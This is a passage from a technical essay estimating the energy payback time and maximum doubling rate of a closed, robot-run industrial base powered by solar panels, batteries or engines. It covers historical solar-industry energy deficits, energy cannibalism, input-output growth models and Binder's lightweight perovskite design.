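| Electrolyte and separator | 15 |
| Running the cell factory | 35 |
| Container, racks, cooling and electronics | 35 |
| **Total** | **150** |

A plausible range is 100 to 250 kilowatt-hours. Drying electrodes and keeping the factory air dry take about as much energy when the production line is half empty as when it is full, so a new factory running below capacity could start near the top of the range.

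If making a battery takes 150 kilowatt-hours for each kilowatt-hour it stores, the battery has to discharge fully 150 times to deliver as much energy as was used to make it. This takes five months if the base drains it every night. A battery kept for cloudy weeks and drained five times a year would take 30 years, and would probably wear out before then.

### Payback for the whole off-grid plant

The reference base uses 876 gigawatt-hours a year, which 400 megawatts of panels would generate at a capacity factor of 25 percent. The earlier design based on Ember's study of Las Vegas has 600 megawatts of panels and 1,700 megawatt-hours of batteries to cover nights and winter as well.

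| Equipment | Energy to make it (GWh) | Years of the base's electricity use |
|---|---|---|
| First 400 MW of panels | 520 | 0.6 |
| Another 200 MW for winter | 260 | 0.3 |
| 1,700 MWh of batteries | 255 | 0.3 |
| **Whole plant** | **1,035** | **1.2** |

The whole plant therefore has a payback time of about 1.2 years, twice that of the panels alone.

Much of the increase comes from wasted electricity. The 600 megawatts of panels would generate about 1,310 gigawatt-hours a year. The base would use 876, the batteries would lose about 65, and the remaining 370 or so would go to waste, mostly in summer. Using all of this surplus to crush rock or make hydrogen would cut the payback time to about ten months, but the base could use only part of it, because the extra machinery would stand idle for much of the year.

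The payback time could be much shorter or longer than 1.2 years. The low case below uses S&P Global's design for West Texas, and the high case uses Newkirk and colleagues' more reliable design for eastern Colorado.

| Case | Panels | Batteries | Energy per kW of panels (kWh) | Energy per kWh of storage (kWh) | Payback (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 430 MW | 1,440 MWh | 1,000 | 100 | 0.7 |
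| Central | 600 MW | 1,700 MWh | 1,300 | 150 | 1.2 |
| High | 900 MW | 2,700 MWh | 1,700 | 250 | 2.5 |

None of these cases includes the energy needed to build the factories that make the panels and batteries. That energy would matter little to a solar company whose factories run for decades, but a base that keeps building new factories would have to supply it.

Engines can provide backup for far less embodied energy than batteries or panels. In the earlier example, five cloudy days left the base 4,900 megawatt-hours short. Making the extra batteries to cover this gap would take about 735 gigawatt-hours and add ten months to the payback time. Making 540 megawatts of extra panels instead would take about 700 gigawatt-hours and add nearly as many months. But 128 megawatts of piston engines weigh about 1,300 tonnes. At 60 megajoules per kilogram, making them would take about 22 gigawatt-hours,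 equal to nine days of the base's electricity use.

If engines supplied power during cloudy spells, the base could also use the smaller West Texas design. At the central energy values, it would recover the energy used to make the panels, batteries and engines in about 11 months instead of 14, but it would have to obtain and store fuel for the engines.

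## How energy payback limits the speed of growth

A closed base has to make each new power plant with electricity from the plants it already has. Making the central off-grid solar design uses about as much of the base's electricity as the finished plant generates in 1.2 years. This limits how fast a closed solar base can grow, and better robots alone cannot remove the limit.

### The basic limit

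Suppose a base's power plants deliver an average power P, and the base spends a share f of that energy on making more power plants. If the plants have an energy payback time of T years, it takes T years of one plant's output to make another of the same size. The base therefore adds capacity at a rate of fP/T a year, which gives:

growth rate = f ÷ T

If the payback time is one year and all the electricity goes into making new power equipment, the growth rate is 1 a year and the base doubles in 0.693 years, or 8.3 months. If only 30 percent of the electricity goes into power equipment, doubling takes 2.3 years.

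The base can double in less than a panel's energy payback time because new panels help to make the next ones. The original panels alone would need a year to generate enough energy to make an equal number of new ones. But panels finished in January help to make those finished in February, and by September the base has twice as many panels as it started with.

The formula leaves out wear, which matters little when the base grows quickly. If a base doubles every year and its batteries last 13 years, fewer than one in 8,000 of them will be due for replacement in the thirteenth year. If doubling takes three years, the share is still only about 5 percent.

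The commenter who called payback a "hard limit" gave a range of one to four years for a panel. With those payback times, the shortest possible doubling time is 8 months to 2.8 years. A real base would take longer because it also has to run its robots and build factories.

### The cost of delay

So far, each unit of energy has turned into working equipment at once. In reality, silicon has to pass through several factories, and a finished panel may wait for its cables and transformer. If the lag is L years, the equipment that starts work today embodies energy that the base spent L years ago, when it was smaller. The formula becomes:

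growth rate × T = f × exp(−growth rate × L)

The growth rate appears on both sides, so the equation has to be solved by trial or by computer. With T = 1, f = 1 and a lag of half a year, the growth rate is 0.70 and doubling takes 11.8 months, compared with 8.3 months without the lag.

| Share of energy spent on power equipment | Doubling time with no lag (years) | Six-month lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
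| 100% | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 2.6 | 2.9 |

A lag never adds more than 69 percent of its own length to the doubling time, so a six-month lag adds at most about four months. That is a modest increase for a base that takes two years to double, but the lag becomes the main obstacle to faster growth when payback is short. If better panels cut the payback time from a year to five weeks and the lag stayed at six months, the doubling time at f = 1 would fall only from 11.8 months to about three.

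### How much electricity can go into power plants

The share f depends on what else the base has to do. In the earlier budget for the reference base, the robots and the servers that control them used 28 of the 100 megawatts, which leaves about 630 gigawatt-hours a year for making things. Copying the base once would take about 830 gigawatt-hours for 50,000 tonnes of machinery and 50 gigawatt-hours for 20,000 humanoid robots, plus the energy to make its power supply.

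| Power supply the base makes for itself | Energy to make it (GWh) | Doubling time with no lag (years) | With a three-month lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piston engines, with gas from outside | 22 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Solar and batteries, low case | 570 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Smaller solar plant with backup engines | 800 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Solar and batteries, central case | 1,035 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Solar and batteries, high case | 2,200 | 3.4 | 3.6 |

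The central solar plant takes more energy to make than all the base's machinery and robots combined. Making it would roughly double the time the base needs to copy itself and use 39 percent of the base's electricity. To double every year with this plant and a three-month lag, the base would have to spend 99 percent of its electricity on making power equipment, leaving almost none for the factories and robots.

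Gas engines hardly slow the base's growth, because within nine days they produce as much energy as was used to make them. The energy a gas-powered base uses is already in the fuel, and the base's growth depends on how fast the gas supply can expand.

These doubling times are rough. The figure for machinery counts some electricity as the fuel burned to generate it, which makes growth look slower than it would be. But the budget leaves out the energy needed to make AI servers and to build panel and battery factories, which would slow growth. A closed solar base using present-day equipment would probably double in about two years, though anywhere from a year and a half to four years is plausible.

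### When the solar industry used more energy than it produced

The world's solar industry has already grown faster than its own output could have supported. Michael Dale and Sally Benson of Stanford University compared the electricity that all installed panels generated each year with the energy needed to make and install new ones. Around 2008, the industry used 75 percent more energy than it produced, according to pv magazine's *New research suggests PV industry is a net electricity producer* (2013). Dale and Benson concluded that the industry probably became a net producer in 2012.

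The share of its energy output that an industry needs for its own expansion is its continuous growth rate multiplied by its energy payback time. Growth of 70 percent a year is equivalent to a continuous rate of about 53 percent. At that rate, an industry using panels with a payback time of 3.3 years would need 175 percent of its output, leaving it with an energy deficit.

The panels' location made the deficit worse. SciTechDaily quotes Dale as saying that Germany then had about 40 percent of the installed market, although its sunshine "isn't that great". The same panels in a desert would have generated about twice as much electricity, so the industry could have broken even years earlier.

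The solar industry could run this deficit because it used energy from outside the industry. Golden (2013), in *Global solar photovoltaic industry is likely now a net energy producer*, reports that most of this energy came from fossil fuels. This history is therefore consistent with the payback limit, but it shows that an industry with outside energy can grow faster than the limit for at least a decade.

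An industry that starts producing more energy than it consumes each year still has to make up its earlier energy deficits. MIT Energy Initiative's *Making Good Energy Choices* (2016) puts the break-even year, when yearly output first exceeded yearly consumption, between 2012 and 2014. The payback year, when the accumulated surplus covered all the earlier deficits, came between 2015 and 2017.

Benson and other Stanford researchers later added storage to the calculation, in a study reprinted by Wind Systems. They found that in 2012 different types of panel needed between 20 and 150 percent of their own output to sustain their growth. Panels made from single-crystal silicon, which now dominates the market, still needed more energy than they produced. With enough batteries to spread each day's output evenly over 24 hours, these panels would have needed about 150 percent of their output. The researchers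 estimated that making batteries took 153 kilowatt-hours of electricity per kilowatt-hour of storage, averaged over several types, which is close to the earlier estimate of 150 for lithium iron phosphate.

Panels have improved a lot since then. At today's world average payback time of about a year, an industry growing by 30 percent a year would need only about a quarter of the energy its panels produce to make new ones. A base that doubled every year would need 69 percent, not counting the energy to make batteries.

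Wind turbines pay back the energy used to make them faster than solar panels do. In a Stanford statement quoted by Scientific American, Benson said that a turbine could do this within a few months, while some panels took almost two years. The Stanford team calculated that onshore wind power could double every year and still produce a surplus, even with three days of storage, if the storage used pumped water or compressed air rather than batteries. Binder sets wind aside because the world does not have enough of it for a vastly larger economy, but a base of a few gigawatts would not reach that limit. A closed base on a very windy site with a suitable reservoir might therefore grow faster than one in a desert.

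### Energy cannibalism

Joshua Pearce, a materials engineer, derived a similar limit for nuclear power. Pearce (2008), in *Thermodynamic limitations to nuclear energy deployment as a greenhouse gas mitigation technology*, treats all the world's reactors as a single plant that has to supply the energy for its own expansion. He calls this a "cannibalistic effect", and people often refer to it as energy cannibalism. The fleet produces no net energy when:

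payback time = 1 ÷ growth rate

If a reactor takes five years to produce as much energy as was used to build it, and the fleet grows by 20 percent a year, building new reactors uses all the energy that the existing ones produce. Pearce estimated that nuclear power would have to grow by 10.5 percent a year from 2010 to 2050 to replace fossil fuels and meet new demand. With a payback time of ten years, it could grow by at most 10 percent a year.

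The formula is sound, but the conclusion about reactors depends on the payback times. Pearce took these from Storm van Leeuwen, whose estimates are much higher than most others and range from 1.5 to 92 years for ore of the same grade.

Pearce's limit is also stricter than the continuous formula, f ÷ T, because he includes a simple lag by assuming that plants built in one year produce nothing until the next. With a payback time of one year, a fleet needs at least 12 months to double under his limit, compared with 8.3 months under the continuous formula.

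Gutowski, Gershwin and Bounassisi (2010) also found that the energy performance of a growing fleet differs substantially from the usual figures for a single system. Kenny, Law and Pearce applied the argument to carbon in *Towards Real Energy Economics*. A low-carbon technology can expand so quickly that making the equipment releases more greenhouse gas than using it saves during that period. The energy limit is stricter for a closed base, because a country can accept a few years of extra emissions but an off-grid base cannot use electricity it does not have.

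### What a whole economy can do

The calculations so far treat power plants separately from the industries that make them. Binder's model covers all of those industries together. *The AI Industrial Explosion* combines the American input-output tables for 2017 with data on the buildings and equipment that each industry holds for every dollar of yearly output, and on how fast they wear out. If nobody consumes anything and all output goes back into production, then for every product:

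output = amount used up in production + replacements for worn-out equipment + growth rate × equipment in use

A computer then searches for the mix of industries that lets all of them grow together at the highest rate. This maximum is called the von Neumann growth rate, named after the mathematician John von Neumann.

A made-up economy with two industries shows how energy payback limits growth. Power stations need 70 tonnes of equipment for each gigawatt-hour they supply in a year, and factories use 0.01 gigawatt-hours to make a tonne of equipment, so the energy payback time is 0.7 years. The factories weigh half as much as the equipment they make in a year, so they need 0.5 years to reproduce their own weight. In this simple case the two times add up to 1.2 years, and the growth rate is 1 ÷ 1.2, or 0.83 a year. Cutting the energy payback time to zero would raise the growth rate to 2 a year,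 the maximum possible with these factories.

In later work on energy, Binder defines an industry's payback time as how long it needs to produce enough of its own product to copy its equipment, including what its suppliers use. Power generation today has a payback time of 0.082 years, or 30 days. This is short partly because much of the energy that goes into a conventional power station comes from burning fuel, which does not count as electricity. Oil and gas extraction, which supplies much of that fuel, has a payback time of 0.111 years.

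If electricity replaces all fuels and solar panels generate it, the payback time for power rises to 1.57 years. The maximum growth rate of the whole economy falls from 1.15 a year to 0.48, and the doubling time rises from 7 months to 17. Multiplying the growth rate by the payback time gives the share of electricity that goes into expanding the power supply. This share is about 9 percent today and 75 percent in the solar economy.

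That is well above the 39 percent in the reference base's budget, because Binder's solar plants take longer to pay back and his factories can copy themselves faster. His payback time of 1.57 years is longer than the seven months to a year estimated earlier for panels alone. Input-output tables, which are in dollars, include many small purchases that a study of individual factories would miss, but they treat every dollar spent in an industry as if it bought the same mix of goods. Even so, under both methods, a closed system takes roughly twice as long to double after switching to solar.

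| Model and power supply | Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model, fossil fuels | 0.79 | 11 |
| Earlier model, solar without storage, 2030 costs | 0.68 | 12 |
| Earlier model, nuclear, 2030 costs | 0.50 | 17 |
| Earlier model, solar with four-hour batteries, 2030 costs | 0.45 | 18 |
| Later model, today's energy sources | 1.15 | 7 |
| Later model, all solar | 0.48 | 17 |

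The figure for fossil fuels is higher in the later model mainly because Binder removed buildings and equipment that exist only for human workers, such as offices, so the economy has less to copy.

The figures for solar with batteries and all solar are almost the same, but this is partly a coincidence. The earlier model includes batteries and the lower prices expected in 2030. The later one, as Binder describes it, has large solar farms and no batteries. Leaving out batteries and offices should have given it a better figure than the earlier model's 0.68, so solar power must cost more in it for some other reason. It may use higher panel prices, or it may assume that the economy needs more electricity to replace fuel.

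The earlier model assumes that one unit of electricity can do the work of three units of fuel, since electric motors waste much less energy than combustion engines. This ratio is reasonable for trucks but too generous for furnaces, where a joule of electricity replaces roughly a joule of heat. A base that makes mostly metal and glass would therefore need more electricity than the model predicts and would grow more slowly.

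The rates in the table exclude construction delays. Adding a six-month lag for buildings and a five-week lag for equipment to the earlier model lowers growth on fossil fuels from 0.79 to 0.66. Scarcer fuel would also slow growth. If oil and gas extraction needed five times as much equipment, the rate without delays would be 0.58, still faster than solar with batteries. If it needed ten times as much, the rate would be 0.41.

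### Are four hours of storage enough?

Binder's solar figure is based on four hours of storage, but nights last much longer. The battery in Ember's design for Las Vegas can supply the average load for 17 hours. According to the Stanford study, spreading a day's solar output evenly could take 2.4 kilowatt-hours of storage per kilowatt of panels, or about 21 hours of average output at the study's low capacity factor.

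How serious this is depends on the power level at which the four hours are measured. Engineers usually rate a battery by how long it lasts at its own full power. If that power matched the reference base's average load, a four-hour battery would hold 400 megawatt-hours, less than a quarter of the 1,700 the base needs. If it matched the full output of 600 megawatts of panels, the battery would hold 2,400 megawatt-hours, more than enough for a night.

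Under the first reading, Binder's growth rate is far too high. Batteries cut it from 0.68 to 0.45. If the time needed for growth kept rising in proportion to storage, 17 hours of storage would cut the rate to about 0.2, and the economy would take more than three years to double. However, a drop of a third is surprisingly large for a battery that holds only four hours of average load, which suggests the model includes something bigger.

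Even a battery that lasts all night would not cover a cloudy week or the shortage of sunlight in winter. Binder acknowledges that the model leaves out the storage, transmission and backup a real grid would need. The 0.45 is therefore best read as an upper limit for solar at 2030 prices, unless another power source covers the bad weather.

### Lemoine's theory of solar-fuelled growth

*Climbing the Energy Ladder* (Lemoine, 2025) examines whether solar power could sustain economic growth indefinitely without new technology. It adds energy to a standard growth model and compares biomass, coal, oil and solar panels. In the model, solar is the only one of the four that can drive long-run growth in output per person, because factories can manufacture panels, whereas oil companies have to find deposits.

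One way this can happen is if panel factories can use energy in place of workers and other equipment. Energy then gradually becomes the only input that matters, and its supply grows according to:

growth rate = share of energy reinvested × yearly output of the panels that one unit of energy can make − rate at which panels wear out

One unit of energy can make panels that produce 1 ÷ T units of energy a year. Lemoine's equation is therefore the payback formula with a deduction for wear.

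In another version, closer to a self-expanding base, robots and energy make both panels and more robots. For growth to last, the numbers of robots and panels have to rise at the same rate. If robots fell behind, the factories would make fewer panels from each unit of energy. If energy fell behind, each robot would have less energy to work with, and robot production would slow. Growth is possible only if panels generate enough energy relative to what it takes to make them, and the threshold is lower when robots are easier to build and last longer.

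The model can also produce what Lemoine calls "energy-scarce degrowth", in which output per person shrinks because the economy cannot make panels fast enough to maintain its energy supply per person. This happens if energy cannot replace the other inputs and the panels are too unproductive.

The theory supports the idea of a closed solar base but is a poor guide to how fast it would grow. In a simulation of the route without robots, output per person grows by only 0.2 to 0.3 percent a year, hundreds of times more slowly than in Binder's model. The number of panels per person rises much faster, but final goods still require human labour, so extra energy adds little to output. Lemoine did not simulate the robot route, and the December 2025 version of the paper leaves the numerical analysis unfinished.

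Lemoine (2025) also uses conservative data for solar panels. An appendix lists their energy return, the energy they yield per unit of energy invested, as 7.75, compared with 10.65 for electricity from gas. If panels last 25 years, this implies a payback time of more than three years, several times the current figure for a sunny site.

In an earlier version of the paper, Lemoine argues that coal and oil economies may have been necessary stages on the way to solar, because a society that ran on biomass could not have spared the resources to develop panels. A new base would have the same problem if it tried to make everything from scratch, but it can buy panels from an economy that has already developed them.

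### Growth by purchase

On the earlier budget, the reference base could double in about a year instead of two if it bought its whole solar plant. In Binder's later model, free energy would raise the maximum growth rate from 1.15 to about 1.5, a doubling time of five and a half months. Industries such as machine tools and steel would then limit growth.

Buying only some of the parts also helps. Making the solar cells takes about a third of the energy needed to make an array, but the silicon in them weighs little more than a kilogram per kilowatt. A base could therefore import finished cells for its first 600 megawatts, containing roughly 700 tonnes of silicon, and make the heavy parts itself without having to build the most difficult factories.

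| What the base buys | Energy it spends on its own solar plant (GWh) | Payback time (years) | Doubling time with no lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,035 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Solar cells | 780 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Solar cells and batteries | 520 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| The whole plant | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

Purchases replace the energy limit with a financial one, which has the same form:

growth rate = yearly spending on new plants ÷ cost of the existing plants at today's prices

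At the price of the Abu Dhabi project, solar power costs about $6 million per megawatt of average load. A base that could spare $2 million a year for each megawatt it used would grow at a rate of 0.33 a year and double in 2.1 years, no faster than if it made the plant itself. To double every year, it would need about $4.2 million a year per megawatt, on top of its spending on factories and robots. AI data centres can bring in $10 million to $12 million per megawatt, but they have to pay for expensive servers out of that.

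Outside investors could cover the gap, just as fossil fuels covered the solar industry's energy deficit. The reference base would need about $600 million for new solar plants in its first year and $19 billion in its sixth. A large technology company could afford that, but a small group would need very profitable products or investors willing to keep doubling their stake.

World production of panels would not limit growth for several years. After five doublings, the base would have an average load of 3.2 gigawatts and own about 17 gigawatts of panels. That is 2.6 percent of world production in 2026, assuming a total of roughly 650 gigawatts.

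| Year | Average load at end of year (GW) | Panels bought that year (GW) | Share of 2026 world production |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.2 | 8 | 1% |
| 6 | 6.4 | 17 | 3% |
| 8 | 26 | 67 | 10% |
| 10 | 102 | 266 | 41% |
| 11 | 205 | 532 | 82% |

The world's panel factories could make considerably more than they now sell, so a buyer could probably take a few percent of their output without causing a shortage. By the eighth year the base would need a tenth of 2026 production, and its suppliers would have to expand. By the twelfth it would need more panels than the world made in 2026. If world production did not grow, the base would have to make most of its own panels by then, and energy payback would again limit its growth.

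Batteries would strain suppliers more at first. At the Abu Dhabi ratio, a base with an average load of 3.2 gigawatts would own about 61 gigawatt-hours of batteries, more than three times as much as that project. It would have to buy about 61 gigawatt-hours more in its sixth year.

A political decision could stop panel purchases much sooner than a shortage would. China makes more than 80 percent of the world's solar panels and nearly all of the wafers, which leaves many sellers dependent on one government's export policy. A base in the United States would also need the U.S. government to allow the imports, and tariffs already make panels much more expensive there than in most other countries.

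A solar base that lost its suppliers would slow down but not shut down, because the panels already in place would keep generating power for decades. A gas-powered base would have to stop work once its stored fuel ran out. If the solar base had also built its own panel and battery factories, it could keep growing, doubling in about two years instead of one.

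## Solar systems designed to reproduce quickly

A closed base that made its own silicon panels and lithium batteries would double in about two years. A lighter, shorter-lived solar plant might let it grow faster. Engineers have worked on versions of this idea since the 1970s.

### The solar breeder

The American company Solarex studied whether a factory could make solar panels with power from its own panels. *Energy Requirement for the Production of Silicon Solar Arrays* (Lindmayer, Wihl and colleagues, 1977) calls such a factory a "solar breeder" and describes a computer simulation of one. The model had up to nine production steps with stocks of half-finished goods between them. On dull days some steps could shut down while others, such as the arc furnace, kept running.

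The rooftop panels supplied what the study called direct energy, which ran the machines, lights and air conditioning. The study counted the energy used to produce the factory's purchased materials and equipment as a debt, and electricity from the panels it sold offset this debt. At the time, a panel took about 6.4 years to generate as much energy as was used to make it. Fast growth increased the debt. Even with improved technology, when the simulated factory put 30 percent of its new panels on its own roof, the debt exceeded the offset throughout the 30-year run.

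Solarex later built a factory in Frederick, Maryland. Clean Energy Authority's *BP Solar to close iconic solar-powered building, refocus solar efforts* dates it to 1981, while Site Selection's *Maryland Spotlight* gives 1982. The Clean Energy Authority article also describes the factory's sloping roof as the largest solar array in the world at the time. A visitor who toured the factory in 1983 recalled in *BP Solar Photovoltaic Manufacturing Plant Closes* (2010) that it was known as a solar breeder because it used solar power to make more solar panels.

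Later accounts do not list which machines the roof powered, but its size limits how much panel production it could have supported. Energy Central's *Solar Re-onshoring* puts it at 200 kilowatts. With 4.33 hours of full sun a day, the American average used by Lindmayer's team, it would have generated about 316 megawatt-hours a year. At an energy payback time of 6.4 years, that would cover all the energy needed to make about 31 kilowatts of panels a year. If suppliers provided two-thirds of the energy, the roof could have supported about 94 kilowatts a year.

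*Photovoltaic Industry Progress From 1980 to Mid 1986* (Watts and Smith, 1986) reports that American companies shipped 4,300 kilowatts of flat panels in 1982 and names Solarex as one of the two companies that dominated the American market. Solarex's factory therefore almost certainly took most of its electricity from the utility. It showed that solar power can run some of the machines in a panel factory, but it was far from a closed base.

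### Machines that copy themselves from desert soil

The physicists Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt proposed a much more complete system in 1995. They drew on Freeman Dyson's thought experiment about a rock-eating machine that would cover a desert with copies of itself. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes Dyson as wanting such a machine because solar energy was abundant but the equipment cost too much, and a machine that copied itself seemed to avoid that cost.

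Lackner and Wendt replaced Dyson's single machine with a colony of specialised robots, which they called auxons. Some would scrape an inch of soil off the desert floor and others would carry it to electric ovens, which would extract iron, aluminium and silicon. A third group would shape these into parts and solar panels, and a fourth would assemble them. The robots would be 10 to 30 centimetres long and would run on an electrified ceramic track laid out in one-metre squares. The colony would double every three to six months.

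In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) found large gaps in Lackner and Wendt's design. Lackner and Wendt listed the elements in desert soil and showed that their process needed no others. They did not show that the colony could make all its own parts, including furnaces, heat sensors and a chip plant, from those elements. Their method of separating the elements also needed temperatures of up to 2,300 degrees Celsius. They acknowledged a high risk that hydrogen, which can explode in air, would leak at 1,800 degrees. Other researchers had preferred to dissolve the soil in acid at lower temperatures. However, Freitas and Merkle saw an advantage in using only common elements, because a colony that needed rare ones would have to process far more soil and would grow more slowly.

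The proposed speed was also ambitious for its time. To double in six months, the colony would need an energy payback time of less than nine months for everything it built, including the robots, ovens and track. Doubling in three months would require less than four and a half. Commercial solar panels in the 1990s still took years to generate the energy used to make them, so the colony would have needed much better panels as well as robots that nobody could build at the time.

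*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* plots the auxons beside other self-copying machines, including a 100-tonne lunar factory that NASA studied in the early 1980s and expected to copy itself in a year. The chart suggests that smaller machines copy themselves faster, but these examples were paper designs, so the trend reflects their designers' assumptions.

### How far ordinary progress would go

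In 2020 the researcher Carl Shulman extrapolated from the solar industry's record. Panels then took about a year to generate the energy used to make them, and that time had been falling along with prices. He suggested that it could fall to a few months once solar supplied a large share of the world's present energy demand, and to weeks or even days if solar production grew far beyond that. He cited algae, which can copy themselves in eight hours, as a sign that such speeds are physically possible. He also pointed out that a panel took several times longer to earn back its price than to generate the energy used to make it, because labour and equipment made up most of the cost. AI and robots could therefore speed up solar growth considerably before energy became the limit.

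Shulman's projection is reasonable as a direction, but at the past rate of progress, it would take a long time to reach payback times of weeks. The price of panels has fallen by 20 percent or more with each doubling of the total number ever made. If the energy needed to make them also fell by 20 percent each time, cutting the payback time from twelve months to one would take 11 doublings, or about 2,000 times as many panels as the world has made so far. At 30 percent, it would take seven doublings, or about 130 times as many. The world's installed solar capacity has more than tripled since 2020, yet Fraunhofer's 2026 review still gives a payback time of about one year. Achieving payback in weeks during a base's first decade would require a new design.

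### A solar plant that lasts one year

In June 2026, Binder published a design for a solar power system meant to reproduce quickly. According to Binder, most of the material in a silicon panel is there to help it survive 25 years outdoors. Equipment in a power supply that doubles every 16 days is on average only 23 days old, so it doesn't need to last that long. Binder therefore designs every part to last one year and to be as light as possible.

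The panel is a plastic film, less than a tenth of a millimetre thick, that robots would unroll on the ground and pin down with steel staples. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre, compared with about 10 kilograms for the glass alone in an ordinary panel. Two stacked layers of perovskite, called a tandem cell, turn sunlight into electricity. The upper layer absorbs visible light and the lower one near-infrared. Perovskites are crystals that absorb light so strongly that each layer needs to be only half a thousandth of a millimetre thick.

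Making a square metre of this film takes about 4 megajoules. The plastic sheets account for nearly half of that, the thin aluminium oxide coatings that keep out moisture for 1.2 megajoules, and the perovskite for only 0.3 megajoules. At 25 percent efficiency in a sunny place, each square metre would average 40 watts after losses from dust and heat, or about 3.5 megajoules a day. The film would therefore generate as much energy as it took to make in 28 hours.

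Adding cables and a converter brings the figure to 1.7 days. The converter raises the voltage so that thin wires can carry power over long distances. Engineers today would choose silicon carbide for the converter's switches, but its crystals grow slowly, so Binder uses ordinary silicon, which makes the converter heavier.

Binder uses iron-air batteries, the type Form Energy makes, to supply power at night. Their main material is iron ore, which takes almost no energy to obtain. Making the whole battery takes 3.8 kilowatt-hours per kilowatt-hour of storage, about a fortieth of the earlier estimate of 150 for lithium iron phosphate. The largest part of this energy goes into the first charge, which turns the ore into metal and uses some energy that the battery never returns. After that, the battery returns only about 55 percent of the electricity it receives, compared with 85 to 90 percent for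 lithium batteries, so the plant needs about a third more film. Binder's totals imply about 12 hours of storage.

The last part is a 1,000-kilometre power line of bare aluminium on steel towers. The towers weigh more than four times as much as the aluminium. Without batteries at the solar farm, the line would have to carry the full midday output and would carry nothing at night, so it would need about 2.5 times as much aluminium for the same average power. Batteries therefore shorten the payback time of a distant solar farm, although they lengthen it for one next to the factories.

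| Part | Payback beside the factories (days) | Payback at 1,000 km (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Film panels | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Cables, converters and power line | 0.8 | 6.6 |
| Iron-air batteries | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| **Total with storage** | **4.3** | **10.4** |
| **Total without storage** | **1.7** | **12.3** |

The table uses the energy that industry needs today to make each material, so none of this improvement comes from better chemistry. If every process reached its theoretical minimum energy use, the 10.4 days would fall to 3.4.

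Binder's energy figure for steel is probably too low for a growing base. He uses 13 megajoules per kilogram, close to the earlier estimate for steel made largely from scrap, but a fast-growing base would have to make most of its steel from ore. At 24 megajoules per kilogram, the 1,000-kilometre design would take about two days longer to generate the energy used to make it. Many of his other material figures partly offset this, because they count the energy in the fuel burned to generate electricity, while he counts the panels' output as electricity delivered.

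### Adding the factories and the delays

With a payback time of 10.4 days, the 1,000-kilometre design could double in 7.2 days if the factories that make it cost nothing. In practice the factories take energy to build, and in a fast-growing system they have little time to earn it back. Binder's formula is:

total payback time = direct payback time + growth rate × capital term

The capital term depends on how long each factory must run before it has used as much energy in production as went into building it. An aluminium smelting cell takes about 16 days. Building it takes 2.6 terajoules (a terajoule is a million megajoules), and making the 810 tonnes of aluminium it produces in a year takes about 62. Over a 20-year life, the energy used to build the cell would hardly matter. But if the system doubles every 13 days, the average cell is only 19 days old, and including the energy used to build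 the cells increases the energy needed for aluminium by about 85 percent.

Binder estimated this time for each of 36 processes. For the 1,000-kilometre design with storage, the capital term is 154 days squared. The highest possible growth rate is one divided by the total payback time. Solving for the growth rate gives 0.054 a day, so doubling takes 13 days.

Processing and construction delays increase the doubling time from 13 days to 16. Most materials take a day or two to process and install, and most factories take two to three weeks to build. A smelting cell or porcelain kiln can take five weeks because its brick lining must heat up slowly.

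| Design | Payback (days) | Doubling time with factories (days) | With factories and delays (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On site, no storage | 1.7 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| On site, with storage | 4.3 | 7.3 | 10 |
| 1,000 km, no storage | 12.3 | 19 | 23 |
| 1,000 km, with storage | 10.4 | 13 | 16 |

The factory figures are less certain than those for materials. Binder used Anthropic's Claude models to help design the solar plant, choose the lightest workable factory for each process and estimate how long it would take to build. He then compared the ten most important factories with today's industries. Most came out one to six times lighter, but the delivery vehicles were 19 times lighter because he assumed they would run around the clock.

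With factories as heavy as today's instead of his light ones, the 1,000-kilometre design would double in 32 days, not counting any delays. If every factory also took 168 days to build, as Tesla's did in Shanghai, the same method would give a doubling time of about eight weeks, which is much longer than 16 days but still far shorter than is possible with any silicon plant.

### What the bound leaves out

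All these doubling times cover energy supply alone, showing how fast a solar plant and the factories behind it could grow if nothing else held them back. Binder allows for decades of engineering progress and assumes abundant robot labour, neither of which a young base would have. He also acknowledges that vehicles, robots and computer chips might grow more slowly than the power supply because they depend on longer supply chains.

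Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, objects that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible "but say very little about its likelihood". This is a fair criticism of using the 16-day figure as a forecast, but a closed base does not need its power supply to double that fast. If its other machinery takes a year to copy, a power supply that generates the energy used to build it in a few weeks is almost as good as one that does so in a few days.

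Binder's design also assumes average sunshine every day. Its 12 hours of storage is less than the 17 that Ember's design needs on an average day in Las Vegas, and it would not cover a cloudy week. If the on-site design had 50% more panels for winter, 17 hours of storage for the night, and enough extra batteries for the five-day cloudy spell in the earlier example, its payback time would rise from 4.3 days to about two weeks.

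### Perovskite panels so far

The perovskite film is the least proven part of the design, though companies do sell perovskite panels. The British company Oxford PV made its first commercial shipment in 2024, and in 2025 the Chinese companies UtmoLight and GCL each opened a factory designed to make about a gigawatt of panels a year. Even at full output, those two factories would make only about 0.3 percent of the solar panels produced worldwide in 2026.

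These products differ from Binder's film. Oxford PV puts a perovskite layer on top of a silicon cell, so its panels still need purified silicon. The Chinese factories put perovskite on glass, which is a good barrier against moisture but weighs about a hundred times as much as the film. Binder's tandem uses perovskite for both layers, and the lower one contains tin, which reacts easily with oxygen. Small cells of this type have reached 28 percent efficiency in the laboratory, but making square kilometres of film at 25 percent is much harder.

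Moisture, heat and strong light all damage perovskites. A year in a sunny place delivers the equivalent of about 1,750 hours of full sunlight, but laboratory tests of all-perovskite tandems have mostly lasted hundreds of hours. Outdoor use is also harsher than testing under a steady lamp, because the film would heat up every day and cool every night. Repeated bending could crack the thin oxide coating and let in water.

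Even if every panel failed after a month, replacing them would use only about 5 percent of the base's electricity, because the film takes so little energy to make. The work would be a greater problem. The reference base would need about 3.4 square kilometres of film, so at that rate its robots would have to remove and replace 11 hectares a day. The old film would also be hazardous waste because it contains lead, about 6 tonnes in a 100-megawatt plant.

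### Batteries, wind and scarce elements

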